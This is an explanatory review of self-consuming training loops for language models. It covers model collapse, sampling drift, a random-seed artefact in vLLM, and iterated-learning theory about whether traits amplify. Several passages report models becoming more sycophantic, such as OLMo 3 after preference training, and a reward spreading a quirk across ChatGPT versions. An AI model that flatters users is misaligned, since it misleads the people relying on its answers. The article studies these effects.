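# Self-consumption and model collapse: does training a model on its own outputs by itself change its behaviour?

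## Training a model on its own outputs, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of existing text to produce new text, one small piece at a time. The main source of training text is the web, where people had written nearly everything until about 2022. Developers now train many models partly on text produced by earlier models, sometimes including a model's direct predecessors. When each model in a series learns from text produced by the one before it, the process is called a self-consuming loop.

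Researchers worry about two effects of such a loop. The better known is model collapse, in which the model gradually loses rare content, variety and finally quality. The other is that an existing habit may grow stronger. A model that flatters its users a little, or leans slightly to one political side, might do so more strongly after each pass, even though nothing outside the loop encouraged it. Researchers disagree about whether this second effect occurs.

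### How developers train a language model

Training comes in stages, starting with pretraining, in which developers feed the model web pages, books and other text and have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Given a question, it may continue with more questions.

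Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same prediction procedure to a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset of example requests, each with a good response. By imitating these responses, the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it.

In preference training, a judge, either a person or a model that imitates human judgements, marks which of several responses to the same request is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to build a reward model, which scores new responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of responses, making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*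 (2026) describes two openly documented pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which run SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Pretraining and SFT train the model to copy examples, while preference training pushes it towards one kind of response and away from another.

### How a model's outputs return to training

A self-consuming loop can form without anyone planning it, because people publish text that models wrote and developers later collect it from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It is highest, at 27.5%,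 on the sites with the fewest important links to them, and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central sites. The 24% figure is not the model-written share of any training set, because it is a share of pages rather than words and developers filter what they collect. Web text also mixes the output of many models with human writing.

Developers also reuse model outputs deliberately. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, Solar Open's developers trained it on about 1.15 trillion further tokens, roughly 80% of which were synthetic, meaning written by models. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), some of this synthetic data came from their own earlier model, Solar Pro 2, and some from several openly available models. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a purer case, in which a model trains on its own varied solutions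 to prepare for reinforcement learning.

A model's outputs can also re-enter training through preference pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some of the responses in OLMo 2's pairs came from the developers' own fine-tuned models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor, reports pairs in which Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on another model's outputs is usually called distillation. A habit that Olmo 3 acquired from those pairs would have come from outside the model, so it would reveal little about what happens when a model learns from its own outputs.

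### The choices that define a loop

Experiments reduce this process to rounds of two steps, in which the current model produces outputs and the next model trains on them. The experimenters choose the rest of the design. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that displayed some tendency, such as superstitious optimism. They then had that model answer open-ended requests for advice, fine-tuned on the answers, and repeated these two steps.

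Experiments can either replace the previous training set with each round's outputs (replacement) or add the outputs to it (accumulation). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two and argues that accumulation fits some real-world conditions better. The web, for example, keeps many of its old pages when new ones appear. Some training loops also add new human text at every round, which *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) lists as the "fresh data loop".

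Researchers also have to decide where each round begins. In restarted training, every round starts from the same original model, so only the data carry over between rounds. In continued training, each round starts from the previous round's weights, so changes to the weights can accumulate. If the original model lacks a tendency, restarted training requires each new model to learn it from the data again, whereas in continued training, once one round has learned it, the next starts with it already in the weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restarted from the same base model in all ten rounds to separate the effect of the data from drift in the weights. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran both versions on professional biographies.

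The sampling temperature and the prompts also affect a model's outputs. A model assigns every possible next token a probability *p*. At a temperature *T*, the program draws tokens with probabilities proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens appear more often than their learned probabilities imply. Guo and colleagues used 0.8 by default. If using a phrase is treated as a single yes-or-no choice, then at that temperature a phrase with a learned probability of 10% appears about 6% of the time, and one with a learned probability of 60% appears about 62% of the time. Temperature carries no information about flattery or politics, so it does not count as an outside signal here, but it favours whatever is already common. Proskurina and colleagues had their model continue the opening words of human-written biographies, or showed it three complete ones as examples, so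 every round used some human text.

The last issue is selection. Guo and colleagues ran their loop with no filter, with a filter that kept a random 70% of the passages, and with one that kept the best 70%, as scored by a larger model on tests of whether a passage conveys its content. The random filter only shrinks the data, while the quality filter also introduces a standard that did not come from the generating model.

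That standard is an example of an outside signal, meaning anything that enters the loop, other than the model's own unselected outputs, and can push it in a direction. Human text, reward models, filters and users' choices are others. A closed loop is a self-consuming loop in which only the model's own outputs enter after the start. Many of the loops that people worry about are not closed. For instance, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which biased outputs influence people's decisions and the results of those decisions flow back into training text. Biases may well grow that way, but the people in the loop could be amplifying them.

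### What it means for a trait to grow

A trait is a measurable behavioural tendency, such as flattery, a political slant or a favourite word. Over the rounds of a loop, a trait can grow (amplification), stay the same (maintenance) or weaken (decay). Suppose a model initially uses the phrase "let's unpack that" in 10% of its answers. The invented figures below show that share over five rounds.

| Outcome | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
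|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 10% | 14% | 19% | 26% | 35% | 46% |
| Maintenance | 10% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Decay | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The small movements in the middle row are noise. Anyone who checks only 100 answers from a model with a true rate of 10% will typically be off by about three percentage points in either direction, so a single step from 10% to 13% is evidence of very little. Experimenters therefore need a threshold. Roe and colleagues had another model score each response from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. With *s* for a model's score, they calculated for each round *j*

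Δ*ⱼ* = *s*(model after round *j*) − *s*(seed model),

where the seed model is the one to which they had first given the trait. They counted a run as amplification if this difference reached 15 points in the fourth round or later.

Other definitions are stricter about how a trait changes from round to round. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the title term as the "progressive intensification" of a model's existing biases. A trait that jumped by 20 points in the first round and then stayed level would pass Roe and colleagues' threshold but fit this definition poorly.

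*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the smaller version of OLMo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement with users after the DPO stage. This large change came from one pass of ordinary preference training on other models' responses, not from a loop in which the model trained on its own outputs.

### Why collapse is not amplification

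Even the term "collapse" has no single meaning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions, including shrinking variety, the disappearance of rare content and rising error on real data. None of the eight requires a particular trait to grow stronger.

The pet phrase shows how variety can disappear without a change in the average. In a simplified closed loop, the phrase starts in 10% of answers, and each model trains on a sample of 100 answers from the previous model and exactly reproduces the frequencies in that sample. Nothing favours the phrase or works against it, but its rate changes by chance, because one sample may contain it 8 times and another 13. Once the phrase appears in none of the sampled answers, or in all of them, its rate can no longer change. After enough rounds, about nine in ten such loops lose the phrase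 and about one in ten use it in every answer. No loop has any variety left, but the average share across the loops is still 10%.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the same separation in a standard example, in which one fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits a new curve to those data, and repeats. The spread of the curve shrinks towards zero, while its centre wanders at random with no preferred direction.

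A trait might also grow while a model shows no sign of collapse. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early, small language model, on its own political writing. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, a summary from the company where several of them work, reports that the model's political slant grew even when countermeasures kept collapse under control. Proskurina and colleagues report that gender bias rose before the usual signs of collapse. If these findings hold up, a developer who monitors only for collapse could miss a growing bias. Conversely, showing that a model has collapsed does not establish that any bias has grown.

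### The hypothesis and the three views

The disputed hypothesis is that in a closed loop, with no outside signal, a trait the model already has grows over the rounds of training. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) offered an early form of this hypothesis, about preferences in vocabulary and tone.

Models learn some patterns more readily than others, and Guo and colleagues argue that training each model on its predecessor's outputs is enough to make these biases grow. They draw on research into how languages change as each generation of speakers learns from the last.

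Others hold that self-training only copies a trait or loses it. In each round, a model imitates the previous model's outputs. According to Roe and colleagues, imitation has a fixed target and loses something in the process.

The remaining view is that the cause lies outside the model. A reward, a filter or users' choices favour certain outputs, and self-training passes these on to the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses this idea mathematically. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case, in which a reward for a playful style helped to spread mentions of goblins through successive ChatGPT models.

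The claims that plain imitation only copies a trait and that rewards make it grow are compatible. The claim that the loop amplifies a trait by itself conflicts with both. This claim is best tested in a closed loop, where growth could not come from a reward or a filter.

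## What model collapse is and how repeated copying causes it

Ilia Shumailov and his co-authors introduced the idea of model collapse in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and published the best-known account in *Nature* a year later. Others had already run self-consuming loops on image generators. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports that Martínez and colleagues found the images became less varied.

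Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare content (the tails of the data). In late collapse, its outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

They attribute this to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds. The main one is statistical. Each model learns from a finite sample, and if something rare is missing from that sample by chance, the model cannot learn it. With infinite data this error would disappear.

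Limited expressive power is another source of error. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can represent only one, it will generate examples in the gap between them, where the data has none. On its own, this error arises only in the first round, because the next model trains on a single cluster, which it can copy perfectly.

The remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, no matter how much data it has. Unlike sampling error, which shifts the model in a random direction each round, this error can shift it in the same direction every round.

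### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Sampling error is the easiest of the three to study, because its effect can be calculated exactly in simple cases. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly several such cases collapse under pure replacement.

One example is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, that is repeatedly refitted to numbers drawn from it. The curve is defined by its centre and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre. Maximum likelihood fits the next curve to *n* numbers from the current one by choosing the centre and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new centre is the average of the numbers, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that average.

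This variance tends to come out slightly too small. The average of a sample lies in the middle of that sample, so the numbers are closer to it than to the true centre. The expected shortfall is one part in *n*. If *V*₀ is the starting variance, the expected variance after *k* rounds is therefore

*V*ₖ = (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × *V*₀.

With *n* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds. With *n* = 10,000, the same 100 rounds would leave 99%.

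Most runs keep less variance than this average, because a few keep a wide spread by luck and pull the average up. Half of all runs have less than about 13% of their variance left. Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, and the published proofs use this version. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because gains and losses multiply, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%.

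The centre of the curve also drifts from round to round. In the maximum-likelihood version, its average squared distance from the starting point equals the average variance the curves have lost. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, that is 63% of the original variance, so the centre is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from where it began. The variety lost within each run reappears as differences between runs. If the centre represented a model's political slant, some runs would move left and others right, and nearly all would produce a narrower range of opinions than at the start.

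### A trait copied exactly

The pet phrase that starts in 10% of 100 answers behaves in the same way. If its share in the current round is *P*, the number of the next *n* answers that contain it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. The expected share in the next round is also *P*, so the expected share after any number of rounds remains 10%.

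Every run ends at either 0% or 100%, and the average share across runs must still be 10%, so one run in ten ends at 100% and the other nine at 0%. With 100 answers per round, a run takes about 65 rounds on average to reach either end, and with 10,000 answers it takes about 6,500.

Rarer content disappears sooner, which is a small-scale example of early collapse. Something that appears once in 100 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100. For something that appears ten times, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data.

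An experimenter who follows a single run could easily mistake this drift for amplification. After five rounds, the phrase's share is typically six or seven percentage points away from 10%, and in about one run in eleven it has at least doubled. Just under half of all runs reach 20% at some point, including many that later lose the phrase. The mistake is more likely when the experimenter tracks many traits. If a model has 20 unrelated habits that each start at 10%, the chance that at least one doubles within five rounds is more than 80%.

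The best protection is to repeat the whole loop several times with different random numbers and average the results. Over ten runs, chance typically moves the average by only about two points in five rounds. Larger samples also reduce drift. With 10,000 independent answers per round, a single run typically drifts by less than one point over five rounds. Undirected drift is therefore a plausible explanation for a growing trait in a small experiment but a poor one in a large experiment, unless the outputs are less independent than they appear.

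### Collapse in trained language and image models

Real models add the other two kinds of error. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the fine-tuned model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on this generated text. They ran this loop five times.

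The researchers measured perplexity on real articles, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. When later training sets contained none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. That was clearly worse, but still much better than the 115 the model scored before any fine-tuning. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

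The outputs came to include more passages to which the original model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. But they also included more passages that the original model would almost never have produced. In one example, by the ninth round a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition of this kind was common. Penalising it did not help, because the models then chose less suitable words and perplexity doubled.

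This experiment differs from the phrase example in two ways. Human text entered every round as prompts, so the loop was not closed. The researchers also generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random. This favoured common content beyond its learned probability, so one cannot attribute the loss of variety to sampling error alone. According to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), research on collapse in language models has generally relied on one fixed procedure for generating text.

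Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared different ways of sampling in closed loops of image generators. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. The researchers trained the first StyleGAN2 model on 70,000 photographs of faces and the first diffusion model on handwritten digits, then trained each later model from scratch on its predecessor's images. They measured quality, meaning how closely the images resembled real ones, and diversity, meaning how much of the range of real images they covered.

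When the models sampled images at their learned probabilities, quality and diversity both fell over five rounds. By the tenth round, the digits were illegible. Developers often sample closer to a model's most typical images because the results look better. When the models sampled this way, quality held up but diversity fell faster.

For the bell curve, Alemohammad and colleagues represent the setting by a factor λ, which multiplies the variance before each draw. At λ = 0.7, five rounds leave about 17% of the variance on average, whereas sampling error alone would leave 95% in the maximum-likelihood example with *n* = 100.

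The generated faces also developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger each round, even without the quality setting. The researchers suggest that it may be a fingerprint of the generator's architecture. This comes close to amplification in a closed loop, because a particular feature grew with nothing outside the model favouring it. Sampling error gives no reason to expect the same pattern to keep strengthening, but a network with a slight built-in tendency to produce it could add a little each round. The evidence is visual and concerns an image defect, but the hypothesis that language models amplify their own traits depends on the same kind of tendency.

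### Self-training in larger language models

OPT-125m was tiny even in 2023, and some researchers had since reported that larger models improve when they train on their own outputs. To find out why, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, studied two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They chose OLMo-2 partly because its developers had released its pretraining data, which made it possible to measure perplexity on the text the models had originally learned from.

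In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. The researchers tried prompts of 64 tokens, 3 tokens and none. With no prompt, no outside text entered the loop. The scores below are averages over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where higher is better.

| No prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
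| 7 billion weights: test score | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7 billion weights: perplexity | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.65 | 11.84 |
| 13 billion weights: test score | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion weights: perplexity | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.96 | 10.24 |

The losses were small, and the larger model's perplexity briefly improved in the first round. But the average test score fell in every round, for both models and all three prompt lengths. Nakamura and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter model write three times as much text and kept only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. None of these filters raised the model's score above the starting level.

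To check whether the training settings had caused the decline, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from the curated corpus that OLMo-2's developers had used for the next stage of training. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6. The larger model's score stayed at 65.3, which is weaker evidence that the settings were not the cause, though it is still higher than the 64.5 the model scored after one round of training on its own text.

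The researchers suspected that the self-generated text lacked variety, but they found no consistent relationship between its diversity and the test scores. Its quality seemed a more likely cause. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the smaller model's unprompted text or the original corpus was better training material, and it chose the original in 86% of cases in the first round and 98% in the third.

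Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement succeeded because of carefully designed prompts, selection and filtering, which bring in outside knowledge. This is consistent with the view that an outside signal causes the change. However, they measured general ability rather than any specific trait, so the decline is evidence of mild collapse but doesn't show what happened to the models' habits.

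### When the random numbers repeat

Some experiments with language models have produced a much faster collapse, in which the same phrases fill the outputs within a few rounds. In their preprint *Break Step* (September 2026), Liu and Han traced one such collapse to the random numbers used to choose tokens.

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In vLLM, a program for running language models, every request in a batch gets the same sequence if they all share one seed. If those numbers favour a certain word at the tenth position, they favour it in thousands of answers at once. Researchers who keep the seed fixed so that others can repeat their experiment get the same sequence again in the next round.

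In each round of Liu and Han's loop, a model continued the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. The figures below show the fraction of four-word sequences in the output that were distinct, at the start and after three rounds, for two versions of StableLM, an open model.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
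|---|---|---|
| One for all requests, the same every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One for all requests, new every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per request, the same every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per request, new every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when all requests shared a seed and that seed was reused in every round. The filter was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

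The sampling rule in vLLM shows why. For each possible token, the program draws a random number *x* from an exponential distribution, then picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to *x*. A token with probability *p* and random number *x* wins with probability

*w* = exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*),

averaged over the numbers that its rivals might get. Averaged over *x* as well, *w* equals *p*, so any single answer is a fair draw. But suppose that a token with a probability of 10% happens to get the small number 0.05, and that all the requests share it. The token then wins in about 64% of the answers. Training on those answers raises its probability, the same lucky number favours it again in the next round, and it wins more often still.

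In four of the loops with a repeated seed, a single phrase ended up in 99% to 100% of the outputs. The core of the phrase that took over StableLM-2-1.6B was absent from all the prompts and from everything the model had initially written with separate seeds, so it was unlikely to be an existing habit. By the third round, the model had learned the phrase from training, and 46% of its outputs opened with it even when each request had a separate seed. The phrase took over because the loop reused the same list of random numbers, but anyone who overlooked the seed might think the model was amplifying its own quirk.

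Using a new shared seed in each round removes the steady push but leaves large random changes, because all the answers in a round still depend on the same draws. In Liu and Han's simplified mathematical model, the variance of these changes for a rare phrase is about a thousand times what it would be with 2,100 independent outputs. One phrase in StableLM-3B grew to 15% of outputs by the eighth round, and one in Minitron-4B jumped to 30%. This is the same kind of drift as with the pet phrase. A batch of thousands of outputs behaves like a very small sample, so some of the many phrases will rise by chance.

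The problem has affected at least one published experiment. Liu and Han examined data from Kazdan and colleagues, who had trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on its own outputs. In one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that one call to the program would write. It is unknown how much this influenced the results, and Liu and Han did not check which other reports of fast collapse have the same cause.

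Separate seeds did not stop all deterioration. Five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly, and after three rounds their perplexity was between a third higher and about double its starting value. StableLM-2-1.6B drifted about as much in restarted training as in continued training. The other three models became incoherent within three rounds, and one of them produced loops of brackets and punctuation. The four-word sequences in their output remained almost entirely distinct, so a measure of variety alone would not have shown the problem. Most of these results come from single runs of models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and all used the same training recipe.

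### The dispute over what counts as collapse

The word "collapse" now covers both a model that writes brackets and an OLMo-2 model that lost 1.3 points on a set of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in use. They argue that researchers often change definitions without noticing, and cite the work of Shumailov and colleagues as an example.

In the bell-curve case, the *Nature* paper proves that the average squared distance between the refitted curve and the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes entirely from the wandering centre, not from the shrinking variance. The result also depends on dividing by *n* − 1 when estimating the variance. The maximum-likelihood version divides by *n* instead, and the centre's average squared displacement then never exceeds the original variance, so the distance stays bounded even as the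 variance shrinks to zero.

They raise a similar objection to the language-model experiment. In the 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. In their view, this counts as collapse if the word means that models begin to produce things unlike any real data, which was the evidence Shumailov and colleagues emphasised. It does not count if the word means that error grows without limit, that whole types of content are lost or that rare content disappears.

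Researchers have also read the same graph in opposite ways because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues, who counted any deterioration, found that the faces still got worse when they kept the original photographs in the training set, and concluded that old data only delays the decline. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which looked for deterioration without limit, cites the levelling-off in that graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

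Researchers disagree about how soon collapse would matter in practice. For a model that copies its samples exactly, as in the phrase example, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds before all variety is lost is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. By this calculation, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. They add that pure replacement is unrealistic in any case.

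This calculation covers sampling error only. The OLMo-2 models scored lower after their first round, which used a billion tokens, and three of Liu and Han's models collapsed within three rounds. Both declines came far too soon for sampling error to be the main cause. Errors in learning are a more likely explanation, and a larger sample does not necessarily fix them. In both experiments, however, each round of training used only new model outputs, a condition that Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

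They forecast that models trained on a growing mixture of human and synthetic text will not suffer a catastrophic or unlimited increase in error. But they expect some rare content to disappear, at a rate not yet known, and warn that the loss may harm minority groups most. Shumailov and colleagues share this concern, because improbable events in the data are often the ones that matter to marginalised people.

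## The case that the loop amplifies traits by itself

Sampling error moves a trait up in some runs and down in others, so it cannot explain a trait that grows on average. A closed loop can push a trait consistently in one direction only if something inside the loop favours the same outcome in every round. The most developed argument that such a bias exists comes from research on how languages change. People find some patterns easier to learn than others, and the effect can build up as each generation learns from the one before.

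### Learning from other learners

Cognitive scientists call this process iterated learning. Each person learns from the previous person's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes two experiments. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed someone a picture of an owl, asked for a copy from memory, and showed the copy to the next person. After 20 rounds people were drawing a cat. In a more recent experiment, people saw a cloud of 20 points around a downward-sloping line and tried to reproduce it from memory. After nine rounds the line sloped upwards. Clouds of random points also ended up sloping upwards, so the final picture depended on what people expected to see and hardly at all on what the first person saw.

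Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain ends. They assume that learners follow Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations. If *h* is a hypothesis, such as a possible language, and *d* is the data a learner sees, then

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*).

The prior, *P*(*h*), is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any data. *P*(*d* | *h*) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and the posterior, *P*(*h* | *d*), is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis after seeing the data. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior broadly, as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and the general tendencies of a learning method. For a language model, this would include the architecture,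 the training procedure and, in restarted training, everything the original model had learned from human text.

Their main result concerns learners who sample, adopting each hypothesis with its posterior probability. After enough rounds, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw and however much data passes between learners. To see why, suppose the hypotheses in a large number of chains already follow the prior. The data they produce then have exactly the distribution that the next learners expect, and averaging Bayes' rule over those data gives back the prior, so the distribution of hypotheses stays the same. Provided that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, no other distribution is stable, and the chains move closer to the prior in each round as new learners apply it again.

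### A trait with a prior of 80%

A simple example shows how fast this happens. Suppose that each answer either flatters the user or does not, and that a learner expects flattery in 80% of answers, with a confidence equivalent to having already seen two answers. If *x* of the *n* answers in its training data are flattering, the average of the learner's posterior is

(*x* + 0.8 × 2) / (*n* + 2).

*The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) uses the same rule for two competing words, with a prior that favours neither. With 50 answers per round, the gap between the expected share and 80% shrinks to 50/52 of its size each round. The table shows the expected share for a trait that starts below the prior mean and one that starts above it.

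| Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 39% | 46% | 57% | 73% |
| 95% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 87% | 82% |

The same rule produces growth in one row and decay in the other. A bias in the learner moves a trait towards a particular level, so it amplifies the trait only if the trait started below that level.

The percentages are averages over many chains. If learners sample from their posteriors, the flattery rates of individual chains eventually spread out as widely as the prior. A prior this weak favours extreme rates, so about half of the chains would end up with flattery in more than 90% of answers, and about one in eight with flattery in fewer than half.

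The pull also weakens as the dataset grows. With 5,000 answers per round instead of 50, a trait that starts at 30% would reach only 30.4% after 20 rounds, and would take about 1,700 rounds to get halfway to its end point. More data does not change where these chains end, but it can slow them so much that the pull no longer matters.

Even so, a bias too small to notice in one round can have a large effect later. Reali and Griffiths tested this with people who learned how often each of two words went with an object, then named objects for the next person to learn from. The first group's responses showed no tendency to settle on one word, but after a few rounds the tendency was very clear. If language models behave in the same way, a developer who compares one model only with the next could miss a bias that would dominate by the tenth generation.

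### Why a model's own habits may already match its prior

The flattery example started from data that did not match the learner's prior. A closed loop usually starts from the model's own outputs, which match it. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers and each round restarts from that model. The prior mean and the share of flattery in the first dataset are then both 10%, so the expected share stays at 10%. For this kind of learner, the expected share of a trait grows only if the data show the trait less often than the original model would.

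Continued training also removes the pull, because each round starts from the previous round's weights. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore treat its last posterior as its new prior. Its outputs would then match its current expectations on average, so learning from them would not push it in either direction. Chazelle and Wang similarly point out that the drawing experiments fail when one person plays every role, because that person remembers the earlier rounds.

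Convergence to the prior is therefore a good explanation for why a chain of fresh learners loses information about its starting point. It does not by itself explain why a model's existing habit would keep growing, which requires learners that exaggerate the habit.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In their example with two languages, each learner sees one object and the word, if any, that the previous speaker used for it. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and learners slightly favour language A, with a prior probability of 60%.

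Half of the time, the languages agree on the object, so the learner can't tell which language the speaker used. A learner who samples would then choose A 60% of the time, while a learner who picks the most probable hypothesis would always choose A. When learners pick the most probable hypothesis, a speaker of B therefore passes B on less than half the time, while a speaker of A passes A on 97.5% of the time. In the long run about 95% of learners speak A, even though the prior favoured it by only 60 to 40.

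The result would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, because it depends only on the rate of mistakes and how much the languages overlap. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly concludes that weak learning biases may be enough to produce patterns with few or no exceptions in human languages. The strongest theoretical reason to expect amplification in a closed loop is that a slight preference can become nearly universal without any reward or filter.

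However, picking the most probable hypothesis does not always exaggerate the prior. If the languages agree on 10% of objects and learners give A a prior probability of 90%, about 76% of learners end up speaking A. Chazelle and Wang show that a chain can preserve its starting language indefinitely if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The amount of data needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In one case that fits their formula, 85 examples for the first learner, 159 for the hundredth and 232 for the ten-thousandth would give a 95% chance of preserving a language with a prior probability of 20%.

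Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Whether this amplifies a trait depends on what the hypotheses are. If they are that the author of the training data is or isn't a flatterer, picking the more probable one could turn a slight tendency into a firm habit. If they are different rates of flattery, the best estimate will be close to the rate in the data, so training will exaggerate it little. A trait that depends on adopting a whole persona might behave like an either-or choice, while the use of a favourite word is more likely to behave like a rate.

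### The argument that amplification is inevitable

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this analysis to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* and call amplification inevitable as long as a model keeps learning from its own samples. Their proof assumes that all models in the chain start with the same prior, follow Bayes' rule, see enough examples and pick the most probable hypothesis before writing examples for the next model. It also allows for an interaction step, in which the model performs a task using what it has learned and discards hypotheses that fail. They conclude that the chain settles on the surviving hypothesis with the highest prior probability, or at least on a local peak.

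In their derivation, a model that learns from *m* examples picks the hypothesis *h* that maximises

(average of log *P*(*d* | *h*) over the examples) + (1/*m*) × log *P*₀(*h*),

where *P*₀ is the shared prior. The part that depends on the prior pushes in the same direction every round, but its weight falls as *m* rises. Suppose that a favoured hypothesis has ten times the prior probability of the current one but fits each example slightly worse, by 0.01 on the logarithmic scale. With typical examples, the model switches to it only if *m* is below about 230. With more data than that, it keeps what it has.

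Ren and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets slow the change, but when the hypotheses are separate alternatives, it can stop almost completely. Small datasets don't guarantee their result either. In the two-language example, 5% of learners still speak language B at any given time, and the chain never settles. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word, although the loop clearly pushes in one direction.

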